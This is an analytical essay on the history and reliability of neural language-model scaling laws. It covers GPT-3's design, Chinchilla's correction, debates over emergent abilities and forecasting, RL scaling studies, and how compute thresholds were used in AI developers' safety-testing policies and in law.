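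The paper's formula for models of the wrong size implies that the departure made little difference. A model of the ideal size could have matched GPT-3's loss with between an eighth and a third less compute. With the same compute, it would have lowered the loss by only 1% or 2%. The team had also erred in the right direction, since DeepMind corrected the scaling laws in 2022 and recommended smaller models and more text. The original scaling laws were a reason to favour size over text, but they did not determine the choice of 175 billion parameters.

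The loss forecast did well. The GPT-3 team plotted the loss of their eight models, together with six tiny ones with as few as 100,000 parameters, and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from a power law. This tested whether the loss kept following a power law more than whether the 2020 law predicted its exact value. The 2020 law gives a loss of about 1.8 for GPT-3's compute, but it describes loss on WebText2, and GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text, so the prediction is not strictly comparable with GPT-3's measured loss.

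The team could not have been sure of this result beforehand. By their own rough estimate, the equations could have stopped holding at the amount of compute used to train GPT-3. They could also afford to train the model only once, so when a bug left some test questions in the training data, they had to estimate how much this had helped the model.

The laws also did not predict whether a larger model would learn new tasks from a few examples, only what its loss would be. The team most wanted to know about this ability, called in-context learning, because it was supposed to make GPT-3 worth building. Loss had tended to fall as performance on many tasks rose, and from this the team concluded only that it was "plausible" that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale.

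## Can predicting loss tell safety researchers what they need to know?

Hernandez said in 2020 that his team measured trends in AI so that other people could make better decisions. If safety was a reason for measuring how loss falls with scale, the plan depended on four assumptions: compute predicts loss, loss predicts what a model can do, a model's abilities predict how dangerous it is, and somebody will act on the forecast in time. Kaplan and colleagues doubted the second from the start. They warned that a smoothly falling loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and used the slogan "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. AI researchers now use the phrase for the idea that adding more of something can change what it does.

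### Forecasting the loss

Compute has predicted loss well, at least for the companies that train the models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most impressive case. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast used only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, the form Henighan and colleagues had used in 2020, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

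OpenAI published this forecast after it had come true, and would have had less reason to publish one that failed. Outsiders also could not reuse the curve, because the graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's actual compute and size, citing competition and safety.

The company wanted predictable training mainly because it is impractical to tune a run that large by trial and error. It also wrote that predicting future capabilities accurately "is important for safety". McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had given much the same two reasons for their 2018 work on batch sizes.

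### From loss to abilities

Safety researchers need to know what a model will be able to do, more than how well it predicts OpenAI's code. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that loss is a poor guide to a model's abilities. The paper came from Anthropic, and its co-authors included five of the ten people who had written the scaling-laws paper. It compared a model's overall performance to a season's average weather, which is much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

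Three-digit addition by GPT-3 models is a clear example of an ability that can improve abruptly while loss falls steadily. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. Under the 2020 law for parameters, going from 6 billion to 175 billion should lower the loss by about 23%. A researcher tracking only the loss and the small models' scores would have had little warning of the jump in accuracy.

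Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. DeepMind's Gopher models with up to 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A group of Google models for writing programs improved very little as their size increased a hundredfold, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size next doubled. Ganguli and colleagues saw no reason why harmful skills should appear more gradually than these harmless ones.

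A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 team went further by predicting results on HumanEval, a coding test made up of short Python problems. A model passes a problem if its program works. The team excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, they predicted its pass rates from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

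The excluded problems show the limit of the method. OpenAI extrapolated from how often smaller models succeeded, which doesn't work for problems those models never solve. The forecast therefore covered only skills that small models already had to some degree. Safety researchers often worry most about skills that no smaller model has shown, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without help.

Sometimes even the direction of a trend is misleading. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to use the odds to judge whether a bet was worth taking, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, so extrapolating the trend would have meant predicting that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

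### Are the jumps real?

While OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, researchers were arguing over whether models gain abilities suddenly as they scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples from other people's results. Performance on these tasks stayed near chance until training compute reached a threshold, then rose well above chance. The threshold varied widely between abilities. Writing out intermediate steps began to help models with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10^19 training operations, while performance on the Word in Context test rose above chance only at 2.5 × 10^24, about 28,000 times as much.

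The GPT-3 team had just trained the largest language model in the world and believed in scale more than almost anyone, yet they underestimated what more of it would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The team thought the network's design or training objective might be to blame and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM beat chance without such a redesign, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

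In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. They write that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while smoother metrics show smooth progress (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). For example, if a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

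| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has several steps and a model gets credit only when all of them are right, a model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% hardly seems to improve at first, and then suddenly seems to learn the task. Partial credit would show the steady progress. When Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real jumps might remain.

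The two sides partly agreed. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They had also said that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. But they did not think this explained everything, because they saw similar jumps on classification tasks, where answers are too short to be partly right. They also could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

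All-or-nothing scoring is often right for safety. An attack on a computer network that needs ten steps does no serious damage if the ninth fails, so the sudden rise in the right-hand column of the table describes the danger better than the smooth rise in the left. Schaeffer and his colleagues offer safety researchers a way to be less surprised, by measuring the separate steps before a model can do all of them. But this requires knowing which task to worry about and what its steps are, and researchers can't learn either from a model's loss.

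#### Loss as a threshold

Du and colleagues (2024) returned to loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. To answer the objection about scoring, they used accuracy and two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all its probabilities. All three improved only after the training loss had dropped below a certain level. The researchers proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

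This result is encouraging for the 2020 research programme because it suggests that it is better to track loss than the number of parameters. If researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute is needed to reach it. But finding that threshold requires training a model that crosses it. A company behind the leaders can learn from their models what to expect at a given loss, provided that its own loss is comparable. The leading company has no more advanced models to study, even though its next model is the most likely to have a new and dangerous ability.

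#### Newer attempts at prediction

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. The score on such a test depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong choices as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 5% to 25%. The model has become better at predicting the correct text, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, researchers would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

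*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) studies tests in which the model writes out its answer. Following OpenAI's work on GPT-4, it fits a power law with a floor to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Allowing many attempts helps reveal rare successes. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail when asked once, but it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. The paper found that changing k affects how predictable the results are, which gives forecasters a setting they don't have when predicting loss. On grade-school mathematics problems, treating model size and training data separately fitted the results better than using compute alone. However, those results came from models already trained, and fitting them is easier than predicting how the next model will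 do.

The dispute about sudden abilities is still unsettled. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still has a section on whether they really exist. The 2025 study of phase transitions reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, which poor scoring would not explain. It looked only at small models, so it is weak evidence about large ones. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that forecasters can predict many test scores if they choose the test carefully and smaller models already show some success at it. That is much more than Kaplan and colleagues could offer in 2020, but forecasters are still far from being able to list what the next model will be able to do.

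### From abilities to danger

Even a reliable forecast of test scores would leave out dangers nobody had thought to test for. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a language model's abilities are hard to list even after training, because users can give it almost any text. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. The developers had adapted the model for role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss anything, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3.

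As a more serious example, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and wording from an earlier experiment with human volunteers. They chose this task because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. People who train a model to predict web pages are unlikely to ask whether it can also produce risk scores for judges, so a harmful ability of this kind can grow unnoticed from one model to the next.

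Danger also depends on things outside the model, such as who can use it, what other software it can control and how well its safeguards work. The same coding ability might help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. A scaling law cannot account for any of this, so a safety team with an excellent forecast of loss would still have had most of its work to do.

### Acting on the forecasts

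People concerned about AI risk have nevertheless used scaling laws, mainly to decide when to worry and when to run tests. Ajeya Cotra, who had commented on drafts of the scaling-laws paper, made the most ambitious attempt in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation went roughly like this:

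1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does, and suppose that a transformative model would need a similar amount to run.
2. Estimate how much training such a model would need, partly from evidence about how the need for data grows with model size.
3. Project how fast computing gets cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and developers' budgets grow, to find the year when somebody could afford the training.

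She did this for several comparisons with biology, including one with all the computation done by evolution, and combined the results. Her median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

OpenAI's researchers had been trying to measure much of this in their studies of compute, efficiency and scaling. But Cotra could not use loss to forecast when AI would become transformative, because nobody knew what loss a transformative model would have, so she used the brain as a substitute. She assumed that a model about as large as a brain, with enough training, would have similar abilities. This avoids the hardest step, which is predicting abilities from loss. Her assumption is a reasonable guess, but the scaling laws provide no evidence for it.

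AI developers later put scaling laws to a more modest use, deciding when to test their models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to run such tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Effective compute is the actual amount of compute adjusted for better algorithms, much as Hernandez had combined compute and algorithmic progress in 2020. Calculating it is a direct application of scaling laws, which give the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same loss.

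Under the 2020 scaling law, four times the compute lowers the loss by only about 7%. Anthropic's rules for frequent testing make sense because even a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability. A developer can predict when a model's loss will have fallen by a certain amount, but has to test the model to find out how its abilities have changed. The scaling law can therefore help a developer decide when to test for dangerous abilities, though it can't predict them.

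AI companies have since come to rely less on these rules. The rules suited a time when most progress came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but models now gain many of their abilities afterwards. Anthropic's first policy already allowed for this by also requiring tests every three months. OpenAI dropped the doubling rule from its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy around regular risk reports in February 2026. Compute is still used as a trigger in law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's.

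### What forecasters measure now

Forecasters now pay less attention to loss and more to what models can do. One popular measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that the model completes half the time. In its first report on the measure, in March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster among the newest.

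A time horizon means much more to a policymaker than a loss of 1.8, because a policymaker who hears that AI can do an hour of a programmer's work, and may soon do a day's, has some idea of what to prepare for. But METR plots time horizons against calendar dates instead of compute, so the trend combines the effects of bigger budgets, better chips and better ideas, and a forecaster who extends it has to assume that all three will continue. The tasks are also tidier than most real jobs, and METR can measure a horizon properly only while its collection includes tasks that the best models usually fail.

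Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tries to get around that last problem by combining many tests into one index. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best explain the models' scores. Exam boards do something similar to compare students who sat different papers. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores connect the two, and the index can keep rising after models have mastered the old test. However, the units mean little by themselves. A model that gains ten points has improved, but the number doesn't show whether it has become better at chemistry or at writing computer viruses. Like loss, the index summarizes general progress, which limits its use to anyone worried about a particular ability.

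### Is there a scaling law for reinforcement learning?

Much of the training that follows pretraining is reinforcement learning (RL) on problems such as mathematics and programming. A computer can check the answers, so this training doesn't need human judges, as RLHF does. In an early 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel said that three years earlier everyone could see how loss improved with compute, but that for RL "there's no publicly known scaling law". Amodei replied that RL showed the same scaling as pretraining. He pointed to other companies' published results on mathematics contests, in which scores rose by a fixed amount each time the amount of training was multiplied by a fixed factor. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures.

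In fact a scaling law for RL had been public since October 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, most of whom had done the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying how the share of problems a model solves grows during RL. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after compute C, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model that has used ten times C_mid has made 91% of its possible gain.

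To test the curve, the researchers fitted it to results from the first 50,000 processor-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then predicted results for the next 50,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. The researchers left the first 1,500 hours out of their fits because early results were unstable, and they tested the model on problems held back from the same collection it trained on. So they predicted an ability directly, without using loss, but it was the ability they were training the model to have.

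The training method mattered far more than network shape had in the 2020 paper. Khatri and colleagues found that different training recipes had different performance ceilings, so no amount of extra compute would let a worse recipe match a better one. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%. An outsider who knows only how much compute a company spends on RL therefore can't use this law to predict how good its model will be.

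Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-shaped curve and the simpler rule of steady gains that Amodei had described on abilities beyond the ones in training. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model and then trained it for another 150, which nearly doubled the compute. Both predicted well for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but were less reliable for coding and planning. The simpler rule was closer when the model was trained only on mathematics. When coding problems were added to the training, the gains levelled off and the S-shaped curve was closer.

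The RL studies extrapolated by only a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute. The studies show that a company can decide halfway through a training run whether it is worth finishing, but they are much less useful to a safety researcher who wants to know what a model will do after a hundred times as much training.

Cheng and colleagues also found side effects that neither rule predicts. They used RL to train models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training could also make a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved before, both rates rose. Its success rate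 on a single attempt went from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its rate of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%. Researchers who knew exactly how much compute and which problems were used to train each model would still have had to test both to find out what else they had learned.

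## What did the results tell other companies about where returns lay?

A company deciding what to train next needs less from a scaling law than a safety researcher does, because it doesn't have to know which abilities a lower loss will bring if it expects a lower loss to make a better product. It still has to decide how to spend its money, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offers much advice on that.

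For companies building models, the most useful conclusion was that scale matters much more than architecture. They had to choose between paying people to find better designs and paying for more chips. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a Transformer's proportions made little difference, which favoured buying chips. Chips were also the safer purchase, because no one can predict when researchers will find a better design.

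The gains also looked predictable enough to budget for, since a company could estimate an expensive model's loss before ordering the machines. Under the allocation rule, a company would put most of any new compute into a larger model instead of more text.

These returns were reductions in loss. Under the paper's compute law, lowering the loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times as much compute, which a cautious company could have found discouraging. Companies could use the paper to estimate roughly how much compute an improvement would take, but they needed other evidence to judge how valuable the improvement would be.

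### What earlier studies had measured

The idea that scale can help more than clever methods was nearly twenty years old. At Microsoft, Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker, and they first tried giving existing methods much more text. They trained four simple learning methods to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", a task for which any well-edited text already contains the right answers. They used up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and accuracy was still rising at a billion. They suggested that researchers reconsider how much to spend on algorithms and how much on collecting text. But their methods were much simpler than modern neural networks, and they didn't measure compute.

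Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of processor time. For each amount of training data, they searched for the model with the smallest error on data held back from training. In all four fields, that error fell as a power law as the training data grew. For models that predict words, doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4%, and two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the error but did not increase the percentage drop from each doubling of data. They wrote that such curves could guide decisions about collecting data and expanding computing capacity.

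Two years later, three of the Baidu researchers made such a budget in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). They set ambitious accuracy targets with experts' help and calculated what it would take to reach them. Datasets would have to grow by a factor of 33 to 971 and models by 6.6 to 456. By simple estimates, training on existing systems would take decades to centuries. Their lessons for chip designers included adding much more memory. They also noted that Google researchers already wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, so the ambition to build giant language models predates OpenAI's paper.

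A group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer still to OpenAI's results. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together on nine collections of images and text. The core of their equation was

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, c sets the floor, and a, b, α and β are constants to fit. (A further step covers models so small that they are only guessing.) In one test on Wikipedia articles, they fitted the equation to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger ones were off by only 0.5% on average.

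In a single paragraph near the end, they also derived a way to allocate compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to m × n, so the cheapest way to reach a given error is the pair of values with the smallest product. At that point, a 1% increase in model size lowers the error by exactly as much as a 1% increase in data:

aα/n^α = bβ/m^β

It follows that the best model size grows as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. If the two exponents are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. This allocation rule came four months before OpenAI's and was much closer to the one developers adopted in 2022. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues offered it only as an example use of their equation. They reported no test of it, and their largest language model had 41 million parameters.

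| Study | Largest language experiment | Loss as a function of compute | Rule for allocating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill | 1 billion words | None | None |
| Hestness and colleagues | 40% of a collection of about a billion words | None, though they proposed projecting compute from data and model size | None |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 100 million words, 41 million parameters | None | Derived but not tested |
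| Kaplan and colleagues | 23 billion tokens, 1.5 billion parameters | Fitted over a hundred-millionfold range | Fitted, with constants |

OpenAI's main additions were therefore the compute law and an allocation rule that a developer could apply directly. They also made scaling up look cheaper than Baidu's work had suggested. By Baidu's figures for models that predict words, lowering the loss by 26% takes 100 times as much text and a model about 23 times as large, which means about 2,300 times as much compute. Under OpenAI's compute law, the same reduction takes about 420 times as much compute. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and text. OpenAI's results also meant that a company didn't have to gather text nearly as fast as it bought chips.

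### Bigger models, the same amount of text

The best trace of the paper's influence on other companies is in the design of the models they built over the next two years.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
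| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The largest model before Chinchilla had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on almost the same amount of text. Developers were apparently content with 300 billion tokens and put their extra compute into size. DeepMind, at least, could have used more text, since it had collected more than two trillion tokens and trained Gopher on about 13% of them.

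Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study that introduced Chinchilla, attributed the pattern to developers following both the 2020 scaling-laws paper and GPT-3's training setup. Their account is good evidence because they worked at a rival laboratory and had no stake in OpenAI's reputation. At Google, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wrote in *Switch Transformers* that they were following the 2020 paper's advice to train large models on relatively little data. To add parameters without adding compute for each token, they built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses only a small part. Noam Shazeer had also co-written the 2017 paper behind Google's trillion-parameter ambition, so OpenAI's results probably encouraged him more than they changed his mind.

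The scaling-laws paper's influence is harder to separate from GPT-3's, since the paper partly shaped GPT-3's design. A scaling law gives a different best size for every budget, so it can't explain why several developers chose nearly the same size. AI21's Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters. In 2022 Meta's OPT had 175 billion, and BLOOM, built by an international group of volunteers, had 176 billion. These developers were evidently trying to match GPT-3. AI21 departed from OpenAI on network shape, giving Jurassic-1 76 layers instead of 96 because other research had suggested that a wider, shallower network would do better.

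Megatron-Turing NLG looks more like the product of a scaling law. Microsoft and Nvidia trained it with about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Under the 2020 rule, the best model for that compute should be about 2.1 times as large as GPT-3 and trained on 1.3 times as much text. The companies instead tripled the size and used a tenth less text. GPT-3 had been smaller than optimal under the rule, so they may have been correcting for that, or they may simply have wanted the largest model.

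Companies had also begun competing to build larger models before anyone outside OpenAI could have read the paper. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. By October, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion and Google one with 11 billion. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, less than three weeks after the scaling-laws paper came out, so it must have planned and trained the model earlier. The largest models had grown more than tenfold in a year without the paper's influence. The paper can at most have encouraged developers to keep building larger models and to neglect training text as they did so.

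### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann and colleagues asked, as OpenAI had, how large a model should be for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways.

The simplest of the three methods to follow starts with a fixed compute budget. The researchers trained models of several sizes, giving each as much text as the budget allowed. Models that were too small couldn't make good use of all their text, while models that were too large used up the budget after training on too little. The loss was therefore lowest at a size in between, which was the best size for that budget. They repeated this for nine budgets and fitted a line through the lowest points. In another method, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. In the third, they fitted an equation with the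 same three terms as the core of the one from Rosenfeld and colleagues.

The methods gave exponents for model size of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.46, well below OpenAI's 0.73. These exponents imply that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text, whereas OpenAI's exponent implied a model about five times as large.

DeepMind then tested the correction on a full-sized model. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on most of the tests, scoring 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%. It was much cheaper to run, because the cost of each answer depends mainly on the number of parameters. A company could therefore get a better model with lower running costs for the same training budget, if it had enough text.

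The correction implied that companies that had just built very large models had gained little from the added parameters. By DeepMind's equation, tripling the number of parameters from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, with slightly less text, should have lowered the loss by less than 1%. Most of the avoidable loss in both models came from training on too little text. The equation describes DeepMind's collection of text, so the exact figure may not apply to these models, but the gain was clearly small for 2.7 times the compute.

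#### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only near the end of that decline. OpenAI had planned nearly all its runs to last about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there, which makes short training look worse than it is.

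This was a plausible cause, but not the main one. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected its method one step at a time. Three corrections brought the exponent down to DeepMind's value: counting the compute used by the network's last layer, shortening the warm-up, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size. A carefully matched decline in the learning rate was not essential.

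The warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at half a million tokens a step. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should train on only a billion tokens, so its ideal run would have ended before the warm-up did. At small compute budgets, this favoured even smaller models, which could train on enough tokens to get past the warm-up. This effect disappeared at large budgets, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it really does.

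Pearce and Song's 2024 explanation, that OpenAI had left the embedding parameters out of its counts, overlaps with the correction for the last layer. A simplified extreme case shows how much this can matter. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding tables, which grow in proportion to the network's width. The parameters that OpenAI counted grow roughly as the cube of the width if the network gets deeper as it gets wider. Suppose a developer makes the network ten times wider and follows DeepMind's advice, increasing the total number of parameters and the text by the same factor:

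- The total number of parameters grows about tenfold, and so does the text.
- The parameters that OpenAI counted grow a thousandfold.
- The compute that OpenAI counted, which is proportional to those parameters times the text, grows ten-thousandfold.

A thousand is ten thousand to the power 0.75, so someone using OpenAI's way of counting would find an exponent of 0.75 even though the true one was 0.50. The bias shrinks as models grow, because the embedding tables become a smaller share of the total. The tables made up most of OpenAI's smallest models and very little of its largest, and many of the models were small enough for the bias to be serious.

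DeepMind's study had flaws too. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of its graphs and found that the equation from DeepMind's third method fitted the data poorly. DeepMind had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. A better fit agreed with the other two methods and with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction to OpenAI's rule still held.

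Other companies all trained their large models on too little text, as the 2020 paper had mistakenly advised. This is some evidence of the paper's influence, since it would be a strange coincidence if they had all come to large models independently and made the same mistake. But a company that copied GPT-3 would have made it too, even without reading about scaling laws.

### Who acted, and when?

The argument for scaling reached at least one rival before the paper did. In her book on OpenAI, Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led research on the safety side of OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language" hypothesis, roughly that AI could become generally intelligent by learning from language alone. If the October date is right, he arrived about three months before the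 scaling-laws paper came out, but Hao also says his arrival roughly coincided with the launch of the GPT-3 API in June 2020, so her chronology is a little loose. Keeping the paper secret would not have kept its main idea inside OpenAI, since researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

Hao reports that GPT-3, not the memo, convinced DeepMind to give this research more resources. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, within six months of the API's launch, and announced it in December 2021.

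The paper itself got some attention among researchers. In August 2020 Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, published *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He moved the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance from 2050 to 2045. He now attributed 65% of progress to compute and 35% to better algorithms, having once guessed an equal split. Irpan compared Baidu's and OpenAI's advice on data and was relieved by OpenAI's, because he had expected the need for human-labelled data to hold back progress. He had changed his forecast before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but he said GPT-3 prompted him to write about it.

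Irpan's explanation for the disagreement between Baidu and OpenAI was partly mistaken. He thought OpenAI's rule that data should grow as model size to the power 0.74 assumed a fixed compute budget. That rule comes from the team's separate work on overfitting, and the rule for a fixed budget requires even less text. If an attentive specialist could confuse the two, many other readers probably remembered only that bigger models were better.

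By February 2021 the work was familiar to theorists at DeepMind. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) noted a run of recent papers on scaling laws, "most notably by OpenAI", and built a toy model to investigate where such power laws come from. This shows that people had read OpenAI's work, but not that a company had committed to buying chips because of it.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, shows how the paper and GPT-3 looked to an enthusiast at the time. Gwern knew the scaling papers, but other companies' large models had made him suspect that the curves were starting to bend. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss stayed on the expected curve and it could learn new tasks from a few examples. He estimated that it had cost about $5 million to train and that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million,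 which a large company or a government could easily afford. He also noted that GPT-3 had used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program.

Gwern nevertheless doubted that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", because he thought the scaling hypothesis was too unpopular and too hard to prove in advance. He thought GPT-3's announcement had sunk "almost without a trace" until OpenAI let some people use the model. He was largely right about the people who controlled funding for about two years, but wrong in the long run.

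Hao's reporting supports his view. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to pool its compute and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources after GPT-3, failed to interest their leaders and gathered what compute they could. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their research without dropping other projects for them. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors invested in scaling without reservation only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

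The word "unqualified" matters because companies had been spending heavily on scaling before ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before the scaling-laws paper but after OpenAI researchers had shown Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. Google announced PaLM, a much larger model than GPT-3, in April 2022. By then investors had put about $700 million into Anthropic, whose founders could point to the scaling laws as their own work. Hao's claim is more convincing as a description of when whole companies reorganised around scaling than of when they first took it seriously. She also relies heavily on interviews, and people who lost an argument inside Google or Meta may remember their leaders as slower than they were.

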